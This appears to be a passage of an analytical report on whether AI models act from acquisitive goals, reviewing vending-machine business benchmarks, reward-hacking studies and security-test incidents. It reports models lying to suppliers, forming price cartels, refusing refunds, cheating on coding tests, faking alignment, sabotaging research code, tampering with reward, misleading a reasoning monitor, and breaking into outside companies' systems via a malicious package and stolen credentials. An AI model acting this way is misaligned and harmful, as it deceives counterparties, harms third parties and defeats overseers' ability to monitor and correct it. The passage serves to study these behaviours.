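It is less clear that the deception caused the gains. Under the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches, or from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, while its sales barely changed. Llama gained more followers while producing less disinformation. Selecting for persuasion can evidently increase falsehoods that do little to persuade anyone.

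### Businesses run for profit

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that its primary goal is to maximize profits and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

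Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares earnings with conduct. Some of the conduct comes from a version of the test in which several models run machines at one location:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
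| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The other supplier matched the $1.00 price.

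The lie worked in that negotiation, but across models the most honest one earned the most. This counts against the idea that misconduct is necessary for good results, though the models also differ in skill. In two comparisons among Anthropic's own models, the model that colluded less also earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned less than Opus 5, which had fabricated supplier bids while reaching a then-record balance, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These comparisons can't establish that honesty reduced the models' earnings, because nobody varied honesty alone.

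These results reveal even less about acquisitive goals. The assigned task was to make money, so a model that only follows instructions and one that wants money for itself would both have reason to build up cash. Lying broke ordinary rules of business, but the models had been told that only the balance would count. It would be more informative to tell some models that the balance no longer matters and see whether they keep trying to increase it.

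A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the published description of Vending-Bench. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were setups, so it placed only small orders and missed wholesale discounts. It came twelfth, a ranking that is better evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves in tests than of how it would run a shop.

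Results from real businesses have been much weaker. When Anthropic let a modified Claude run a small shop in its office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A model strongly motivated to make money should have refused, if it was competent enough to understand what was happening.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported that each business had $1,000 and that the rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's five ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's five made 11 sales in total and lost about $203 each. An owner who kept the manager with the smallest losses after 77 hours would therefore have kept the one that spent the least.

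### From cheating to sabotage

Training a model on a distorted measure can change how it behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They began with a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it further on a mixture in which 1 percent of the material was invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending a program early so that it appeared to have passed.

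They then trained the model on real coding tasks that allowed such cheating and that Anthropic had used in developing an earlier Claude. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used it as a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for their study.

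Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat but did not fully stop its misconduct when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misconduct.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, its misconduct elsewhere fell substantially. A likely reason is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to be the kind of agent that breaks rules, whereas cheating with permission teaches it only how to pass these tests. Two models can therefore cheat in the same way for the same reward and develop different dispositions, which is the same difficulty that Novak and Pell's identical results present.

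The study counts against the first explanation, because a coding trick is no use in a conversation with a malicious user. A drive for high scores doesn't explain sabotage well either, unless the model acted as if a grader would reward it. But harmful behavior in many settings need not come from one stable goal, such as gaining power, because the model may have learned something broader and vaguer that resembles a character more than a plan.

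A larger experiment gave a different result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models did any of these things to the same degree.

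This time, the model gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed to want it, but appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, or that it cared about rewards beyond the current task. A drive to score fits this pattern much better than an acquisitive goal does. The two experiments used different models and preparation, so we can't tell which difference produced the broader misconduct in 2025. But they do show that a developer can't tell which motive a model has acquired just from knowing that it has learned to cheat.

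Anthropic has had trouble keeping such flaws out of its ordinary training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as ways to cheat, broken tasks and faulty settings.

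### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of why four Claude models had, between them, gained access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The models were looking for a piece of secret text on a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to sign up for an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried out payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number with, but neither worked. It then used a free email service to open an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It uploaded three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's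 database.

Mythos 5 went after money, credentials and access, in each case for the next step of the exercise. Someone who saw only this list of actions might mistake it for a system like Pell. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In some cases the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic first said in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was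 unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize it as real.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward whatever let it continue, and that it had acted recklessly to finish the task. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had similarly found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

The other models responded to different facts. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized the systems were real. In most reruns, though, it kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

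All this supports the two simpler explanations over an acquisitive goal. Training may have rewarded persistence so often that the models kept going out of habit, or they may have had a drive to complete the exercise strong enough that they ignored the harm. The reruns can distinguish a mistaken belief from recklessness, but not habit from a drive to succeed. Anthropic also can't rule out that a model would have found a later use for its access, because the models had an exercise to finish throughout the runs.

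Mythos 5 did not hide its actions, but this is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. And a monitor that read its reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic found no single cause in training. Severe cases were rare, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up the same four incidents and no others as bad. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic was assessing its own products. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no fully satisfying explanation for misconduct by one of its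 agents.

### How models respond to incentives

An acquisitive system should respond to what it stands to gain, so researchers have also tested whether models respond to incentives. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Adding incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on success, but changing the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

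Su treats the allocation of resources as an incentive, but extra computing power would improve the performance even of an agent that wanted nothing. The failure of the prompts is more relevant. They may have failed because the models didn't care about the offer, didn't believe it, or were already trying their best.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models payoffs that they could calculate. The experiment adapts Holmström's model of teams, in which a worker bears the whole cost of an effort but receives only part of its benefit. An agent could answer a question of its own for a sure 0.35 points or pay a fee, k, to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. If it paid, the team succeeded, and its share of that success was worth s points. It therefore came out ahead by helping only when

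s > 0.35 + k

Helping benefited the team even when it left the agent worse off. With a fee of 0.10, for instance, a self-interested agent would help if its share was above 0.45 and leave its partner to the hazard if its share was below that.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like that agent. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when its share was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as precise. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold, but it helped in 46 percent of all the cases where helping lost it points, and Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of them. Both Claude models could identify which choice earned more points, and they sometimes put the partner's safety first in their written reasons.

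So some models follow a stated payoff, as incentive theory assumes. But GPT-5.6 Sol's precision is not a sign of greed, because the points were its assigned objective and had no other use. Fable 5's generosity also depended on the setting. In a fuller version of the game, where both agents made their own choices, its rate of helping fell from 56 percent when help was free to 6 percent when the fee was 0.15.

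Malenfant also used an automatic procedure that rewrote a model's prompt to raise its score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of agents paying to uncover hazards fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The rewritten prompt relied on a pattern in the game. The most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so the agents could avoid it without checking. When Malenfant changed the pattern, the same prompt succeeded 12.5 percent of the time under one arrangement and never under another.
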